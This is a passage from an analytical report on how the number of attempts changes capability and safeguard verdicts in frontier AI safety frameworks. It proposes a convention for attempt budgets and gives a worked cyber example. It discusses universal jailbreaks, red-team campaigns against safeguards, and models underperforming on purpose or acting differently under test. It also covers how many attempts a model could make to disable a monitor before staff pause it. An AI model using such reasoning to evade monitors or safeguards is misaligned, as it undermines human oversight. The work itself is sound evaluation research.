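The model also assumes that a novice makes a fixed number of requests a day and gains little from making more. This is plausible for someone following laboratory advice that takes days to carry out, but not for an attacker who can generate 1,000 exploits overnight and test them all. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is hard to make where a few requests could cause great harm.

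Red-teamers may submit answers for grading as often as every five minutes, with no penalty for wrong ones. This overstates what a novice could do, since a novice who followed a wrong answer would lose time. Clymer and colleagues describe a more realistic version that penalises each wrong submission heavily, but it works only if the red-teamers don't already know the answers.

The paper also simulates the publication of a universal jailbreak that reduces the time needed to evade the safeguards to zero. With its illustrative inputs, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, because novices needed time to make use of the jailbreak. A developer who could fix the problem or restrict access within a month would therefore act in time. The simulation assumes that the published jailbreak doesn't lead more people to attempt misuse, so the real margin could be shorter.

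## Setting one convention for thresholds and reports

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a frontier safety framework, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers many of the same topics. None of the thresholds described below specifies how many attempts a model gets, so two developers can apply the same threshold to equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions.

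### What the frameworks fix

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to a decision rule for capabilities. OpenAI sets an indicative threshold for each automated test in advance. To try to measure everything the expected attacker could get out of the model, it uses the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version that almost never refuses. It also treats each round of testing as a lower limit on the model's capabilities, because people may later find better ways to use the model. But a threshold of, say, 50% could apply to one attempt or to 12. A group of senior staff weighs the scores with other evidence and can consider the number of attempts, but no rule requires it to.

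OpenAI promises to choose a measure and an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. Its examples of measures include the red team's "success per resources", which relates successful attacks to the time or money spent on them. It suggests the same measure for testers who try to create new accounts without detection. This measure is close to an attempt budget, but the examples are only illustrative and include no amounts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, which gives it an opportunity to state that level.

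OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the EU, describes some risk tiers in terms of reliability. In the second of three tiers for loss of control, a model can "reliably" evade detection. That suggests pass^k, the chance that every attempt succeeds, but OpenAI doesn't specify a success rate. If "reliably" meant 90% of attempts, a model that evaded detection in 80% of attempts would fall short of the tier, even though it would have a 96% chance of evading detection at least once in two independent attempts.

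Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is less specific about capability tests, and Anthropic writes that it can't yet give detailed advance notice of which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. For known biological and chemical weapons, it recommends safeguards that are hard to get around "reliably" and "sustainably". That standard suits a weapons project that needs dozens of answers over several months, but not a cyberattack that needs a single working exploit. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic covers in its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic published that framework, which sorts capabilities into tiers, to comply with a California law, SB 53.

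Anthropic also promises that its classifiers will remain at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Whether a new classifier meets that standard can depend on how many attempts the test allows. In the earlier comparison of two defences, SAGE stopped a larger share of attempts than LlamaGuard, but attackers succeeded on slightly more requests against SAGE within 100 attempts.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the frameworks of 12 companies, quotes a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on how many such actors there are and how often each one tries, but the definition gives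 no figure for either.

The EU code's Safety and Security Chapter offers providers of the most advanced models a way to meet some of their duties under the AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* explains. Measure 4.1 of the code requires companies to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), companies must also explain how their thresholds guide decisions to accept risk. A success rate on hacking tasks can be measured with any number of attempts, so requiring measurable tiers doesn't by itself make two companies' tiers comparable.

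An attempt budget would be no more precise than the numbers these companies use elsewhere. Anthropic's tests for automated research include whether AI progress has doubled in speed and whether models could replace its researchers at no more than five times the cost. OpenAI has a similar threshold, based on making a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

### How a verdict flips with the number of attempts

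Indicative thresholds take several forms. OpenAI's threshold on SecureBio's virology test is 31%, an expert's score. Anthropic has used a score of 0.80 on long virology tasks and, in a test covering ten pathogens, success on all ten by at least one method. The number of attempts can change whether a model meets each of these thresholds.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering each question correctly on a test with a 31% threshold. With three independent attempts per question it scores 27%, and with four it scores 34%. In general, if every task has the same chance of success p, the score reaches a threshold T once k is at least

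ln(1 − T) / ln(1 − p).

Here that is 3.5, so the fourth attempt takes the model over the threshold.

The 0.80 threshold applies to a graded score, but the same problem arises if testers report the best of several runs. Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A single run has about a 16% chance of reaching 0.80, while the best of five has about a 58% chance.

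Even a rule that requires success on every pathogen becomes much easier to meet with repeated attempts. The table uses a 50% chance of success per attempt on each pathogen.

| Attempts at each pathogen | Chance of at least one success on all ten |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 99% |

Counting success by any method adds further attempts. A tester who tries three methods once each has made three attempts at every pathogen.

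The verdict on a safeguard can change in the same way. If a developer accepts at most a 5% chance of a bypass and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the safeguard passes a test of 51 attempts but fails a test of 52.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Under such a rule, the verdict depends on how well the test could have detected the capability, and failing a single attempt at each task is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability than failing all of 20 attempts.

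OpenAI adds that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability but can't show that a model has it. Pass@k often provides this kind of evidence. A low score after many attempts is good evidence that an attacker with the same tools would also fail, but a high score may reflect guessing or successes the attacker could not recognise.

### Existing standards for reports

Several published recommendations already cover parts of the problem. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A report that follows it gives the number of test items and runs, a measure of uncertainty, and representative statistics such as the mean and maximum. It also describes the safeguards active during the test and any comparison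 of an automated grader with human graders or other automated ones.

Under the standard, developers should state which results, if any, would rule a dangerous capability in or out. They should also state what would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. A developer who registers them in advance can't choose between pass@1 and pass@12 after seeing both.

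McCaslin and colleagues note that their standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. A developer could follow it fully while allowing 30 attempts in a capability test and one in a refusal test. The researchers designed the standard for chemistry and biology but expect it to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for its classification of biological safety tests and its work on the risks of publishing sensitive details.

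*EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, recommends that testers specify attempt budgets and multi-attempt threat models in advance. It found no protocol that developers applied consistently across the frontier models it examined. Developers used different attempt budgets, judges and assumptions about attackers. The review did not count a high attack success rate as stronger evidence when the attempt budget or the judge was unclear.

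### A proposed convention

The six steps below are a proposal, not an existing standard. They combine STREAM's reporting items, *EvalSafetyGap*'s use of budgets set in advance, and OpenAI's idea of measuring success relative to resources. The main additions are that capability and safeguard tests use the same actor's budget, and that both verdicts use the upper end of the uncertainty range. A developer could adopt the steps in its own framework or in a template such as the one METR (2025) released into the public domain.

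#### Step 1: name the actor and the harm

The developer describes who might cause the harm, what they can already do, and what they would need from the model. The developer can start from existing frameworks. For novel weapons, Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes. For known biological and chemical threats, OpenAI considers novices with a basic technical background.

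The developer also defines success for each kind of test. In a capability test, success might be an exploit that gives control of a test server, and in a safeguard test it should involve comparable help from the model. Deciding what is comparable will take some judgement because, as Anthropic notes, developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

For misbehaviour by the model itself, the actor is the model and the harm might be deleting data or disabling a monitor.

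#### Step 2: fix the budget before testing

The developer states how much money and time the actor could spend, then works out how many attempts that allows. If an attempt costs $50 and takes a few hours, someone with $1,000 and a week can make 20 attempts.

When the model is the actor, the attempt budget depends on how quickly people can stop it. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. For likely violations of a critical security boundary, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. A model that makes one attempt every two minutes could make 30 in that hour, so a monitoring test should include at least that many attempts after the first detection.

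Numbers of attempts such as 12 and 30 are arbitrary unless someone connects them to an attacker. Setting a budget also takes judgement, but critics can dispute it with evidence, such as what criminal groups spend on comparable attacks. If the developer publishes results for more than one budget, critics who think $1,000 is too low can look up the result for $2,000.

A common budget for the whole industry would be harder to justify, because threats differ and costs change quickly. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic argued that a federal transparency law should not lock in technical approaches that may not make sense later. The convention is consistent with that view because it requires developers to disclose and justify a budget but lets each choose its own.

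#### Step 3: use that budget on both sides

Both tests assume the same actor with the same money and time. The number of attempts can still differ, because an attempt to get past a safeguard may cost far less than an attempt at the task. If a safeguard attempt costs $5, including replacing banned accounts, $1,000 pays for 200.

A real attacker would have to split the budget between the two hurdles. Giving each test the full budget is simpler and more cautious. A developer who needs a more precise estimate can split the budget in the joint calculation.

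OpenAI used to rerun capability tests on the protected model, but it now calls that practice flawed and assesses each safeguard more thoroughly instead. Under the convention, testers still attack the safeguards directly rather than rerun capability tests, but they do so with the resources that the capability test assumed.

Testers also need enough skill. Anthropic set a goal of building an automated red-teaming system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes the goal as completed in October, after a comparison with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. Comparing total findings is a useful way to measure the testers' strength, but it doesn't show what either side could find for $1,000.

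A safeguard that fails at random will eventually fail if the attacker gets enough attempts. A developer may object to many-attempt scores for this reason, and it is a good reason to test with a realistic budget instead of a very large number of attempts. Bans and detection limit how many attempts that budget will buy. If the safeguard still fails within the budget, the product has a real weakness. The developer can respond by reducing the chance that each attempt succeeds or by making attempts more expensive, for example through faster bans.

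Developers need to reconsider old thresholds when they change the number of attempts. Even with many attempts, some capability scores stay below 100% because some tasks remain beyond the model.

#### Step 4: report the curve from one attempt upward

The developer publishes the score for one attempt, for the full budget, for several points in between and ideally for one point beyond the budget. It also gives the number of attempts at which the verdict changes. If the budget allows 20 attempts and the verdict changes at 11, a moderate error in the budget wouldn't change the verdict, but if it changes at 19, the budget needs a stronger justification.

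The curve also keeps old scores useful under a new convention, because readers can compare its first point with older single-attempt scores. If a developer kept the number of successes for each task, it can recalculate an older model's scores. If it kept only an average, it can rerun one older model under the new convention to connect the old and new scores.

#### Step 5: use the upper confidence bound for both verdicts

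The developer treats the capability threshold as crossed if the upper confidence bound on pass@k reaches it, and accepts the safeguards only if the upper confidence bound on ASR@k is below a limit set in advance. In both tests, more uncertainty makes the cautious decision more likely.

Testing less therefore no longer makes a safeguard look safer. Twenty separate attack campaigns without a success give an upper bound of 13.9%, which is above a 10% limit. The developer would need at least 29 such campaigns to pass.

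OpenAI has set partial precedents. It refers to "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, one response in its Preparedness Framework is to use a conservative upper bound on what the model would otherwise have scored.

The rule will sometimes classify a harmless model as dangerous, which can unnecessarily restrict legitimate users such as security researchers. The developer can reduce that risk by running more tests. Reports should give the central estimate so that readers can see whether the verdict depends on strong results or on a small sample.

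The bound covers only chance variation in the runs and in the choice of tasks. Developers need a separate margin for the possibility that someone will build better supporting software, or that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

#### Step 6: state how the attempts were made and graded

The report gives the number of tasks and runs per task. It also states what changed between attempts, whether the attacker could learn from failures, when testing stopped, and how often the grader was wrong. The grader needs the closest checking on the side with more attempts.

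Publishing all this could lead a developer to choose a small budget to pass, or to tune its safeguards to the attacks in the test. Attackers might conclude that they only need to exceed the published budget. Publishing a result from beyond the budget as well would expose a safeguard that fails soon after the budget runs out, and an outside reviewer could check whether the budget was realistic. The developer can keep the test prompts and successful attacks private. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and including a statement from that body in the public report.

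### A specimen entry

The entry below is for an invented cyber threshold. The actor is a three-person criminal group that can run published hacking tools but can't write exploits. The harm is a working exploit for a flaw in common server software within a week of the flaw's disclosure, when many companies haven't yet installed the fix. The group can test exploits on a private copy of the software, so it can recognise a success and retry safely.

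| Item | Capability test | Safeguard test |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $1,000 and seven days | $1,000 and seven days |
| Attempts this buys | 20 per flaw, at $50 each | 200 per campaign, at $5 each |
| Model tested | Helpful-only version | Public product with all safeguards |
| Success | Exploit gives control of a test server | Model completes the exploit work without a block |
| Size of test | 40 flaws, 40 runs each | 60 campaigns |
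| Dependence | Same prompt, fresh start for each run | Attacker learns within a campaign but not between campaigns |
| Stopping rule | Complete all 1,600 runs | Stop a campaign at success, 200 attempts or seven days; no extra campaigns |
| Grader check | Staff reproduced an exploit for each solved flaw | Staff confirmed every bypass |
| Limit set in advance | Crossed if the upper bound on pass@20 is 40% or more | Sufficient if the upper bound on ASR@200 is below 10% |
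| Result | 37%, upper bound 48% | 5%, upper bound 12.4% |
| Verdict | Treat the threshold as crossed | Safeguards not shown to be sufficient |

In the capability test, the model exploited six flaws in 20 of 40 runs each, another six in four runs each, and another six in one run each. It never exploited the other 22. The unbiased estimator gives the following curve.

| Attempts at each flaw | pass@k | Upper bound |
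|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 14% |
| 5 | 23% | 32% |
| 10 | 29% | 39% |
| 20 | 37% | 48% |

These are approximate one-sided 95% bounds based on the variation between flaws. For pass@20, the standard deviation across the 40 flaws is 43.8 percentage points, so the bound is 36.7 + 1.645 × 43.8/√40, or 48%. The bound first reaches 40% at 11 attempts, which would cost the group $550, so the verdict would be the same with little more than half the assumed budget.

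In the safeguard test, the developer counts how many campaigns had succeeded by each point. The bounds come from the exact binomial method.

| Attempts in each campaign | Campaigns that succeeded | ASR@k | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 60 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0 of 60 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 1 of 60 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 200 | 3 of 60 | 5.0% | 12.4% |

The safeguard verdict is more sensitive to the budget. Two successful campaigns out of 60 would give an upper bound of 10.1%, just over the limit. The verdict therefore changed when the second campaign succeeded, between the 51st and 200th attempts. A full entry would give the exact attempt and add a result beyond the budget, for example at 400 attempts.

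The same data would support different decisions under other conventions, if the developer kept the limits of 40% and 10%.

| Attempts counted | Capability verdict | Safeguard verdict | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One on both sides | Not crossed (14%) | Sufficient (4.9%) | Release without extra safeguards |
| 20 for capability, one for safeguards | Crossed (48%) | Sufficient (4.9%) | Release with current safeguards |
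| The same budget on both sides | Crossed (48%) | Not shown to be sufficient (12.4%) | Strengthen the safeguards or test further |

The second row is the mismatch that the convention is meant to prevent.

One can reasonably object that this much testing is expensive, since the capability runs would cost $80,000 and the campaigns up to $60,000. To reduce the cost, developers can test more flaws with fewer runs each, which is often more efficient. If the developer had spread the same 1,600 runs over 80 flaws and found the same pass@20, the upper bound would have been about 46% instead of 48%. A developer who already expects the model to cross the threshold can treat it as crossed and spend the money on testing safeguards. For tasks that cost thousands of dollars per attempt, developers may be unable to afford a full curve, but many attackers can't afford a large number of attempts either.

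A developer whose safeguards narrowly fail may want to run more campaigns. If it runs another 60 and again finds three successes, the total is six in 120 and the upper bound falls to 9.6%, below the limit. But a developer who extends the test only after failing gets two chances to pass, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds. The specimen's stopping rule therefore excludes extra campaigns.

A developer who may want to run a second batch can plan for it from the start and use a stricter 97.5% bound each time. Six successes in 120 campaigns would then give an upper bound of 10.6%, and the safeguards would still fail. At the same 5% success rate, a total of 160 campaigns would lower the bound to 9.6%.
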